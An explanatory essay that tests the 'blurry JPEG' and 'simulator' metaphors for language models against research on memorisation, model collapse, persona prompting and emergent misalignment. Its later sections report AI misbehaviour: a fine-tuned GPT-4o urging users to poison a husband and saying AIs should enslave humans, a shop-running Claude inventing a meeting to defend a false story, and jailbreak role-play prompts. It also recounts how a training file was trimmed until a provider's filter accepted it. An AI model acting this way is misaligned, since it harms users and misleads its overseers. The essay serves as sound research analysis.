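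In his blog post *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, Barak accepted that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are small compared with the internet, but objected that Chiang treated this as the essential fact about ChatGPT. Chiang had asked how much use a blurry JPEG is to people who still have the original, and Barak replied that ChatGPT already had 100 million users when the essay appeared. That answers the question about usefulness, but it does not show that the comparison is wrong, because people could also find a lossy copy useful. Barak also noted that by May 2023 Chiang had moved on to comparing AI to the consulting firm McKinsey. Chiang used that comparison to describe the economic risks of AI, so he was not necessarily retracting the earlier one.

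### Whole books, word for word

Chiang's claim that exact wording does not survive was doubtful even in 2023. Since at least 2019, researchers had been studying how models reproduce passages from their training text. The most detailed test so far is *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), which examined 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download.

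The researchers moved a window through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each correct token. To check that models could not reach this threshold by guessing, they ran the test on books published after Llama 3.1's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to it.

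Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. It had memorised George Orwell's *1984* almost entirely and about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but less than 1 per cent of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. The model wrote out the Harry Potter book nearly word for word when given only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and a program that inserted chapter headings. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

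Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of a random sample of passages from the book collection, but far more of a few famous books. Chiang's claim is therefore roughly right for the typical book and completely wrong for those few. A JPEG applies the same compression settings to the whole picture, whereas this model kept some books almost intact and nearly nothing of others. Repetition probably explains much of the difference, because popular books and quotations appear on the web many times. Cooper and colleagues found that models from different companies had often memorised the same famous passages.

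A lack of space would not have prevented this. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, which would take up roughly 22 kilobytes at Chinchilla's compression rate for Wikipedia. A capacity of 31.5 gigabytes could hold more than a million books of that length if the model used it for nothing else.

### Copies of copies

Chiang expected the web to become "a blurrier version of itself" as people published more text generated by language models. He compared training on such text to photocopying photocopies. Bender and colleagues had already predicted that models would train on each other's output, but Chiang added that quality would fall each time they did.

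The best-known evidence for Chiang's view is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024), which first circulated in May 2023, three months after his essay, and appeared in *Nature* the following year. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new dataset of the same size. They then fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled architectural history. The model nine generations later produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

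This degeneration, called model collapse, starts with rare material. Suppose one text in a million mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. If none does, the next model, trained on those texts, cannot learn the fact. Each generation loses some rare facts, much as each photocopy loses some fine detail.

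The result depends on discarding the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of it in each round, performance fell only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested this directly by training several small language models on simple stories. Prediction errors grew from one generation to the next when each generation's output replaced the earlier text, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier text.

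They also proved a version of this result for a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replaces old data, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is proportional to n. If the data accumulates, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i², because the growing stock of earlier data dilutes it. The total error then stays bounded, since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64.

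Some losses can occur even when the original is kept. In an experiment with pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and that details such as glasses disappeared. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which has some of the same authors, reviewed 28 studies and found eight definitions of model collapse. It concluded that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, mainly that developers delete their earlier data, but that the loss of rare material is a real danger.

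Chiang made an early, testable forecast. He was right that models get worse when they are trained repeatedly on model output, but the leading models have kept improving while AI-written text spread across the web. He ended his essay by asking how useful a blurry JPEG is when you still have the original. Developers also still have the original human-written text, which is part of the reason their models have not degraded.

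### Training on a model's output

Chiang made one short-term prediction, that OpenAI would have made every effort to keep text by ChatGPT or any other language model out of GPT-4's training data. He said this would unintentionally confirm his analogy. OpenAI did not disclose how it had assembled the data, but the prediction would have been a weak test of the analogy even if it had. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so only text from earlier models could have got in. A company that rejected the JPEG metaphor might also have excluded such text because nobody had checked it.

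Chiang's more general test was whether companies would be willing to train new models on model output. They have been, which counts against his view. He suspected that it would take a major breakthrough before models wrote text good enough for this. Later in 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li published TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Very small models trained on these stories could write simple, coherent English.

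Developers now produce such synthetic data on a large scale. *BeyondWeb* (2025) explains that high-quality web text was becoming scarce and that developers had responded by building ever larger collections of text rephrased by models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduced a public collection of this kind with 486 billion tokens, more than GPT-3 trained on. Chiang had said that ChatGPT rephrased the web, and he doubted that doing so had much value.

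The effect of training on synthetic text depends on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no sign of degradation when models trained once on a mixture of rephrased and natural web text, but model-written text in the style of a textbook produced some of the patterns of model collapse. *RePro* (2025) warns that indiscriminate use of synthetic data can cause models to lose rare knowledge. Developers therefore choose and mix the text carefully. The people who built the 486-billion-token collection, for example, combined it with original web pages.

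Companies also commonly train models on the output of stronger ones, which is called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic place restrictions on using their models' output to build competitors, which they would have little reason to do if the output were useless as training material. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models.

By Chiang's measure, the output has become good. It is harder to establish whether it is as good as the input, which was his condition for giving up the metaphor. A distilled model can be weaker than the one it learned from, as a copy would be, and rephrased text still takes its content from human writing. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers departs more clearly from the metaphor, because checking a model's attempts adds information that was not in its output, while saving a JPEG again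 adds no information about the original picture. Training on the checked attempts can therefore make the model better than it was when it wrote them.

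## The simulator of characters: what it implied about prompts and roles

The simulator metaphor suggests that we can predict how a model will continue a prompt by considering who would plausibly have written the text so far and how that writer would continue it.

### The network and its characters

In "Simulators", janus compared the network to the laws of physics, which have no wishes, although some of the things they govern do. Similarly, GPT-3 could write a general planning a battle, and the opposing general in the same scene, without having any stake in the outcome.

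janus disputed the idea that GPT-3 is an agent that wants to predict text well. Such an agent should steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, try to improve itself and resist being switched off. janus saw no reason to expect this of GPT-3, because prediction training never rewards a model for the consequences of what it writes. The argument applies to base models but not to models trained with reinforcement learning, which does reward consequences. janus left open how far such training would move a model away from simulation.

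In the essay, janus also wrote that a model trained to predict can simulate a character with any aims, and with any degree of skill up to the network's own.

Three months later, *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) made the idea more precise. Andreas argued that a language model can infer some of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's likely author, and that these inferences shape what it writes next. He illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements by a single, unidentified author.

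Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. Its own articles fell into the same three groups, in nearly equal shares. A simple probe of the network's internal activity at the fifth token identified the type of author it was imitating 98 per cent of the time. That is about as good as possible if each token is one statement and the two sets are equal in size and do not overlap, because an author who believes everything will draw the first five statements from a single set one time in 16, and at that point looks the same as a consistent one. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of consistent author, the network wrote statements from that author's set 89 per cent of the time.

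The encyclopedia as a whole has no coherent beliefs, but the network learned that most of its authors do. One can write the general idea as a sum over possible authors:

P(next words | text) = Σ P(next words | author, text) × P(author | text)

A prompt affects the probability of each author. Andreas stressed that real models only approximate this and often fail to keep a character's beliefs consistent.

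Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds applied the simulator view to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), published in *Nature* later that year. They compared a chatbot to an improvising actor who settles on a character only as the scene goes on. They argued that a chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions does not choose one at the start, and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it should sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. This prediction is testable, because a chatbot that had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. It no longer applies to a model that can write the object down in hidden reasoning before the game starts, an exception that Shanahan and colleagues had noted.

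"Role play with large language models" proposed a test for why a chatbot has said something false, which is to regenerate the answer several times. If the chatbot is making something up, the answers should vary widely. If its training data contained the error, it should repeat the same falsehood. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer might also repeat itself, but it would tell different lies to buyers who know different things about the car.

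Like janus, Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models. They warned that the distinction between the simulator and its characters might start to break down after reinforcement learning.

### What the word rules out

In a long review posted under janus's essay, one critic called its central claim wrong. The critic wrote that simulating something means working out how it changes from one moment to the next and applying that rule repeatedly, and doubted that GPT-4 does this with the people whose text it predicts. For example, some web pages print a hash, a scrambled code computed from a piece of text, followed by the text itself. The writer started with the text, computed the hash, and put the hash first. To predict the text from the hash, a model would have to unscramble it. The writer never did that, so simulating the writer would not help.

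Others replied that janus had made no claim about what happens inside the network. They read janus as saying that the text develops step by step, and the network supplies the rule for adding each token. The critic then asked what the word "simulator" ruled out, since almost any system that runs in steps would qualify. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, also works forward from one position to the next.

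The best reply used AlphaZero as a contrast. Given the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, AlphaZero would continue with the moves it rated best rather than play like Carlsen, because its training rewarded winning. A network trained to predict recorded games should continue in Carlsen's style, and should continue a beginner's game with a beginner's mistakes. The word "simulator" therefore does rule out a system that does its best whatever the prompt. But the person who gave the reply conceded that "simulator" is no more accurate than "next-token predictor" and is mainly a convenient way to group several ideas.

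Zack M. Davis also agreed with the critic that language models are predictors, and thought janus should perhaps have picked a word other than "simulator". To Davis, the important point was that prediction had copied intelligence from data, which earlier writers on oracles, genies and agents had not foreseen.

Another reader distinguished simulating from emulating. In this usage, a weather service emulates the atmosphere when it divides the air into small cells and calculates the physics of each. DeepMind's GraphCast simulates the weather, because it learned from past weather which conditions tend to follow which. A language model would be a simulator in the same sense. This answers the objection about inner workings, but most people would call the cell-by-cell calculation a simulation too, so janus's word makes the misunderstanding likely.

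The dispute left a usable rule for forecasting what a base model will write, which is to work out what probably produced the text so far and expect more of the same. The critic accepted that the rule gives reasonable predictions, and was largely right that it only restates the training task. The rule is still more helpful than "autocomplete" because applying it means considering the supposed author and not just the last few words. It works less well when a model draws on more knowledge than any one author could have.

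The critic had also met people who concluded that language models could never surpass humans because they only simulate humans. Models have since surpassed people at many tasks, but janus never predicted that they couldn't. Janus's essay argued that a model can learn more from its data than the most capable person in that data demonstrates.

### Asking for an expert

If a prompt selects a character, asking for an expert should produce better answers. Early tests gave this prediction some support. Andreas discussed tests of GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the web is wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were truthful. The share rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought about them carefully, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None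 of the prompts revealed the answers. Andreas concluded that a good prompt identifies, as exactly as possible, the person whose beliefs and aims the model should simulate.

Kong and colleagues reported in 2023 that giving ChatGPT a suitable role raised its score on a set of algebra problems from 53.5 to 63.8 per cent. They suggested that the role had led the model to write out its reasoning. Some researchers derived role prompting directly from the metaphor. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) describes a role prompt as a way to make the model favour characters that suit the task. One of the paper's two tasks was to make conversation more human-like, which depends more on manner than on knowledge.

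Many early experiments with personas were weak. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, often without specifying which one. Some did not test the models without a persona, so they could not show that the persona helped.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, and later extended it to models released in 2024. They tried 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". For each role they asked 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in subjects from law to physics. Some prompts told the model that it was, for example, a lawyer, and others told it that it was talking to one. They used models from four open families,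 all fine-tuned to follow instructions.

No role did significantly better than giving no role, and some did worse. Matching the role to the subject, such as a lawyer for a legal question, raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points compared with other roles. Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question after seeing the results would have raised the score considerably. This does not show that certain roles suited certain questions, because guessing at random 162 times, once for each role, would almost certainly produce the correct answer to a question with four options. When the researchers trained programs to choose the role in advance, most did little better than picking one at random.

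Luz de Araujo and colleagues found slightly more favourable results when they tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas improved performance or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best case was Llama 3.1 70B, which improved on 37 per cent of tasks when the prompt named an expert in the field of the particular question, such as ancient history. But with very narrow experts, one of Google's Gemma 2 models did worse on 22 per cent of tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

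Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models irrelevant details, such as that their name was Gustavo or their favourite colour was green, and in some cases performance fell by almost 30 percentage points. The researchers reported the worst result from each set of names or colours, so the typical effect was smaller, but a person's favourite colour should not affect their algebra at all. A supporter of the simulator view could say that such a prompt makes the model simulate a child introducing himself at school, but could have explained the absence of an effect just as easily.

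### Manner and knowledge

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) separated the effects of personas on knowledge questions and on the refusal of harmful requests, which earlier tests had often mixed. They gave six open models 12 personas, including subject experts and a "safety monitor", each written at several lengths. These percentages show the effects of the shortest and longest versions.

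| Test | No persona | Shortest persona | Longest persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, correct answers (expert personas) | 71.6 | 68.0 | 66.3 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful requests refused (safety monitor) | 53.2 | 62.1 | 70.9 |

A longer description made the models better at behaving like the character and worse at answering knowledge questions. On MT-Bench, where another language model grades open-ended answers out of ten, expert personas raised scores by up to 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science and engineering questions. They lowered the coding score by 0.65. In one example, a writing persona turned a vague email to a supervisor into a courteous one with a subject line and three specific requests, and the grade rose from seven to nine. In another, a model given a maths persona wrongly answered an easy dice question that it had answered correctly without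 the persona.

Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with abilities learned in post-training, such as tone, format and refusing requests, and interfere with knowledge from the original training. The MMLU results fit this well, but the MT-Bench results fit less neatly because reasoning scores rose while mathematics scores fell. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to better formatting, but they offered this explanation after seeing the scores. They also found that in models that had learned to reason from a stronger model's output, almost any persona helped with reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the task, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the character.

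Telling today's assistants that they are experts has failed as a way to improve their answers to factual questions. This counts against the simulator view only if the model would otherwise write as someone less competent. Suppose that a base model can answer as a careful author, who is right 80 per cent of the time, or as a careless one, who is right 40 per cent of the time. If a plain prompt makes the two equally likely, the model will be right 60 per cent of the time. A prompt that makes the careful author 90 per cent likely raises this to 76 per cent. But if post-training has already made the careful author 95 per cent likely, the model starts at 78 per cent, and even a perfect prompt can add only two points. These figures are invented, but the calculation follows from the sum over authors.

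The same reasoning explains why Professor Smith helped. TruthfulQA consists of questions that careless authors usually answer with a popular error, so changing the simulated author can change the answer. An MMLU question about accounting mostly tests the network's knowledge, and no character can supply knowledge the network lacks. In 2022, janus wrote that the network's ability limits its characters. By January 2023, people who used the metaphor were describing ChatGPT as a simulator that training had confined to one helpful character. Anyone who combined these two points could have forecast that expert prompts would add little to an assistant's knowledge, but apparently nobody published that forecast before the large tests.

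The view also implies that roles should lower performance more easily than they raise it, because a network can imitate someone less able than itself but not someone more able. The conspiracy prompt on TruthfulQA fits this, as do the education results in *Principled Personas*, which tested personas ranging from "uneducated" to a graduate. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, performance tended to rise with the persona's stated level of education in 51 to 88 per cent of tasks. A system that did its best regardless of the prompt would not show this pattern. But smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no clear pattern.

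All three studies tested models tuned to follow instructions, whereas janus, Andreas, and Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models, which lack that tuning. The studies are therefore good evidence about how to prompt assistants but weak evidence about base models. They also used open models much less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

### The Waluigi effect

In March 2023, a writer using the name Cleo Nardo drew a more alarming forecast from the simulator view, arguing that training a model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it. Nardo called this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a hero in Nintendo's Mario games. One of Nardo's reasons was that stories often pair a hero with a matching villain. Another was that reversing a character takes much less information than specifying one. Someone who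 has described an honest, polite, law-abiding assistant in detail can describe its opposite by adding one word.

Nardo wrote shortly after Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened some users and told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him. Users had also been getting ChatGPT to play an assistant without rules since December 2022. The Waluigi effect was therefore an explanation of these known cases and a forecast only for later models.

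The forecast is difficult to score because "easier" needs a comparison. A base model will write a villain for anyone who begins a story about one, so training it to be a harmless assistant can hardly make villains easier to obtain in general. A narrower version, that a trained assistant switches to its own opposite more easily than to an unrelated character, is more plausible. To test this, researchers would need to measure how much prompting each change takes, before and after training.

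Nardo also expected long conversations to end up with the villain. A villain can pretend to be good, whereas a good character would not behave badly, so a single bad reply gives the villain away and there is no way back. The second half of this is sound, but it does not follow that the villain becomes more likely as the conversation goes on. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the character is a villain who behaves well in 90 per cent of replies. After 20 good replies, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a villain at

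0.05 × 0.9²⁰ / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.6 per cent

Each good reply is evidence that the model is simulating the good character. However long the conversation, the chance that a villain ever appears stays below the original 5 per cent, unless the user pushes the model towards one or the model keeps poor track of its character. Real models may keep track well or badly, but the simulator view alone gives no reason to expect a drift towards villainy.

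The study by Hu and colleagues is relevant to Nardo's claim, although it used a prompt, not training, to create its safety monitor. Some of the attacks asked the model to play a character free of all restrictions. If describing a protective character made its opposite easier to elicit, a longer description should have made these attacks more successful, but the models refused more of them. Experiments in which narrow fine-tuning makes an assistant broadly malicious are a better test of the claim, because they change the model itself.

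### The assistant in a blazer

The simulator view is most persuasive when an assistant talks as if it had a human life. In April 2024, the Associated Press reported that Meta's assistant had told a Facebook group for New York parents that it had a child in the city's schools. In spring 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office. The assistant claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television series. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to contact the company's security staff. It was April Fool's Day, and the assistant then explained the episode as a prank, citing a meeting that had never taken place.

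Shanahan and colleagues had explained in 2023 why models sometimes talk as if they were human. Nearly all the characters who say "I" in the training text are people, with bodies, families and a wish to stay alive. A model that continues a conversation among parents will tend to write another parent, and one playing the manager of a small shop may well say it will deliver an order in person. They similarly explained Bing's declarations of love as a role drawn from the many stories about love triangles.

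But Shanahan and colleagues also made a more specific claim, and Anthropic's shop is evidence against it. They wrote that a chatbot "will not role-play the character of a human" if its prompt describes it as a language model and its training data explains what that means. The shop's instructions described Claude as a digital agent that needed people to do physical work, but Claude still claimed to be wearing a blazer. Shanahan and colleagues could reply that a long conversation can override the opening description, as they say elsewhere in the paper. But then their view is consistent with both an assistant that stays an AI and one that plays a human shopkeeper, so it no longer predicts which one a user will meet.

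The slips also do little to favour the simulator over rival metaphors. The parrot and autocomplete metaphors predict that a model will repeat what people say about themselves, and people often mention their children and clothes. The simulator metaphor better explains what happened next in the shop, where the assistant defended its story, became alarmed when people doubted it and invented a meeting to explain it away. A character who believed he had a blazer might well behave that way, but repeating stock phrases about clothing would not require any of it.

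## The simulator of characters: what it implied about fine-tuning

A prompt affects one conversation, while fine-tuning changes the network's parameters and so affects every later one. If a model writes by inferring what sort of character is speaking, training it on a certain kind of answer should make it more like the people who give such answers, even on subjects the training didn't cover. The best-known example came from an experiment that researchers had designed for a different purpose.

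### The insecure-code experiment

In 2024, researchers at Truthful AI, a Berkeley nonprofit led by Owain Evans, were testing whether models can describe habits acquired through fine-tuning. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that a model trained to prefer risky bets called its approach "bold", although words such as "risk" did not appear in the training examples. The researchers wondered whether a model trained to write insecure code could describe that habit too.

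The researchers collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for a simple piece of code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code that hackers could exploit. Nothing in the examples mentions the flaw. OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training file at first. In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, his account of the discovery, Jan Betley describes removing the most suspicious-looking examples until the file passed. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time.

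The fine-tuned model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment, meaning how far it shared human values, at only 40. The computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. But when the researchers asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, it eventually gave a hostile answer. In later tests the model wrote that AIs should enslave humans, chose leading Nazis as dinner guests, and advised a user who was tired of their husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze.

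Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, a paper they released in February 2025, gave the effect its name. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. To find the cause, they trained other copies of GPT-4o on different data. Evans (2025), in a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, summarised the results for eight open-ended questions:

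| What GPT-4o trained on | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that nobody had asked for | about 20 per cent |
| Secure code | none |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for | almost none |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | almost none |

The third row is the most informative because it shows that insecure code alone did not cause the effect. The code was the same as in the first row, but the user gave a reason for wanting it, such as a class on computer security. The fourth row concerns a "jailbroken" model, one that no longer refuses harmful requests. The insecure-code model, by contrast, still refused most harmful requests but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

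Code was not essential either. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers with ones that have bad associations, such as 666 and 1488, a neo-Nazi symbol. It then gave harmful answers to questions formatted like the training data. Two sets of ordinary number lists had no such effect, according to the published peer reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of the study.

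### How large the effect is

The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers had selected. On 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was 5.9 per cent, Quanta Magazine reports. An unmodified GPT-4o almost never gave a harmful answer. But a critic calculated that the jailbroken model did nearly as badly as the insecure-code model on the 48 questions, so the difference between those two models depends partly on the questions.

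The rate also depends on which language model grades the answers. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* describes repeating an experiment with a published rate of about 21.5 per cent. With a newer version of GPT-4o as the judge, the rate was 9.85 per cent. Two other judges scored the same answers at 5.75 and 0.5 per cent.

Later experiments make it unlikely that the effect is an accident of grading. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) trained small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. Versions of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen then gave harmful answers to general questions 18 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a Qwen model trained on insecure code. Even a model with half a billion parameters showed the effect. In another study, GPT-4.1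 gave harmful answers 48 per cent of the time after training on insecure code.

The critic who compared the jailbroken model objected that bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are much closer to each other than either is to insecure code, so the new experiments showed a less surprising kind of generalisation. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* similarly warns against counting answers in which a model just brings up its training topic, for instance by giving risky financial advice when someone asks what it wishes for. Turner and colleagues had checked for this and found that 90 per cent of the harmful answers from the model trained on extreme sports had nothing to do with sport.

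### Who expected it

Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues described the experiment to other researchers and asked them to predict the result, without revealing that they already had a surprising one. Evans told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people in this "little survey" did not expect what the team had found. The team does not seem to have published the number of participants, the exact questions or the answers. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that specialists did not generally expect the result, but we cannot tell from it how improbable they thought the result was, or whether those who knew the simulator metaphor predicted it better than the rest.

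When asked whether anyone had predicted the effect from theory, Evans said he knew of no model or argument that implied it. Betley does not mention a theory in his account either. He does not know why he asked the model about its alignment, since the experiment was about code. He adds that the effect was very weak with 2,000 examples, so a stricter check by OpenAI might have hidden it. The team's final wording of the question about humans and AIs produces a harmful answer only about 5 per cent of the time, and Betley had asked it far fewer than a hundred times.

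One referee for *Nature* called the result very surprising, but another thought that earlier work made it "readily explicable". Researchers had already found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls refusal, so the second referee reasoned that training on a narrow set of bad examples could weaken refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that weakened refusal would explain a jailbroken model, whereas theirs still mostly refused harmful requests.

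### Training as evidence about a character

Evans offered an explanation in April 2025. A malicious assistant would be more likely than an aligned one to write the insecure code, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Since all the examples are bad, none pushes the assistant to stay good on other subjects.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turned this into a general account of AI assistants. All three work at Anthropic, and they credit the idea to earlier writers, including janus, Andreas, and Shanahan and colleagues. In their account, a network learns to simulate many characters in its original training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training on a response y to an input x should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in reply to x.

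Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | character, x) × P(character | x)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the network starts with three hypotheses about the Assistant: it is careful (98.9 per cent probability), careless (1 per cent) or malicious (0.1 per cent). When someone asks for simple code, the careful character leaves a security flaw in it 2 per cent of the time, the careless one 30 per cent and the malicious one 60 per cent. Each training example with a flaw multiplies the three probabilities by 0.02, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively, and dividing each result by their sum makes them add up to 100 per cent again.

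| Examples with a flaw | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 84.6 | 12.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 23.9 | 54.4 | 21.7 |
| 5 | under 0.1 | 23.8 | 76.2 |
| 10 | under 0.1 | 1.0 | 99.0 |

The first two examples mainly suggest carelessness. But a careless programmer would not leave a security flaw every time, so malice soon becomes the better explanation. The network can then apply what it has learned about malicious people to questions about dinner guests and husbands.

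The same calculation explains the behaviour of the copy of GPT-4o trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code. If all three characters would supply it 90 per cent of the time when asked, each example multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so their shares do not change and the Assistant remains careful.

The prediction that harm will spread to other subjects depends on an assumption about which characters are candidates. A fourth character might sabotage code but be kind and honest about everything else. If this character leaves flaws as often as the malicious one, no number of coding examples will change their relative probabilities. Evans argued that the narrow saboteur starts out far less likely, because hardly anyone in the training text has such an odd personality. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption that the simulator metaphor does not supply.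 Even if the narrow saboteur starts out a hundred times less likely than the malicious character, it becomes the more likely of the two within ten examples if it leaves a flaw every time and the malicious character does so only 60 per cent of the time.

Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating. After 6,000 examples, exact updating would make malice practically certain, but GPT-4o gave harmful answers at most a fifth of the time. A malicious character might often hide its malice, which would lower the rate, but then the account does not predict any particular rate. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it too strong to treat fine-tuning purely as updating on evidence.

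### Whether the result was obvious

A supporter of the simulator view argued in 2026 that emergent misalignment is obvious to anyone who applies the theory with care. The supporter first asked who would repeatedly put security flaws into code when nobody had requested them. Incompetence is a poor explanation, because the training examples contain no other mistakes. The remaining candidates include a spy, a disgruntled employee, an assistant preparing exercises for a security course, and an internet troll who damages code for fun. Most trolls are offensive on every subject, so a model that gives some weight to this character should sometimes praise Nazis.

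The candidate characters also show why the result was hard to forecast. The spy would behave well outside coding to avoid being caught, and the course assistant would have no reason to behave badly. If the fine-tuned model had stayed polite, the same theory could have explained that by giving more weight to the spy. After the rate of harmful answers was known, the supporter put the troll's share at perhaps 20 per cent at most, which is close to that rate.

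The supporter admitted that results often look obvious in hindsight, and that people guided by the theory had not found this one first, though they could have run the experiment at least a year earlier. Betley had told the supporter that his team knew janus's essay but had not used it as a guide. The discovery therefore cannot be credited to people who worked from the metaphor.

The supporter did point to one earlier statement as a forecast. Around the start of 2024, the same writer had warned that a base model learns every kind of manipulation from human text, and that training with human ratings would reinforce any trick that fooled the raters. But the warning was about behaviour that raters reward directly, such as flattery and false confidence, which chatbot users had already noticed. The writer did not predict that training on one fault would produce unrelated ones, so someone who accepted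 the warning could still have expected a model trained on insecure code to do nothing worse than write insecure code.

Nardo's Waluigi effect, proposed in March 2023, came closer, since it attributed an assistant's bad behavior to the training that makes it good. Betley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning base models, which have had no such training, and found emergent misalignment in them too. OpenAI later got the same result with a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. Nardo's explanation is therefore not needed for emergent misalignment, although it may still apply to other effects.

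The base models also gave some support to the simulator view. After training on insecure code, they gave harmful answers 58.2 per cent of the time when the chat format labelled the speaker "Assistant", but only 5.6 per cent of the time when the label was "User_2". A general loss of restraint should have affected both speakers about equally, whereas a change in how the network predicts assistants will behave should mainly affect the speaker with that label.

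Even this clue had conflicting explanations. In an online discussion of the base models, one person suggested that fine-tuning had removed good behaviour the models had never firmly learned. Another suggested that the models had been trained on so much chatbot text that they treated the strange examples as a sign of a very unusual chatbot. The second person found it worrying that both explanations seemed plausible.

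*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post from March 2025, proposes instead that the model had lost its inhibitions. When asked questions such as what excited it most, the model gave answers that sounded far more human than GPT-4o's. These answers fit a model whose assistant character has weakened, but they also fit the simulator view, because most characters in the training text are human. The model still refused harmful requests, which is harder to reconcile with a simple loss of inhibition.

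The simulator view explains the result better than the parrot and autocomplete metaphors do. Someone who expected a model to repeat patterns in its training data would have predicted more insecure code, and perhaps code in reply to questions unrelated to programming. Both happened, but neither metaphor explains the antifreeze. The simulator view does, although its explanation came after the result was known.

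### Tests that came after the idea

Once the character explanation was public, people could use it to predict further results. The order of events is different in each case.

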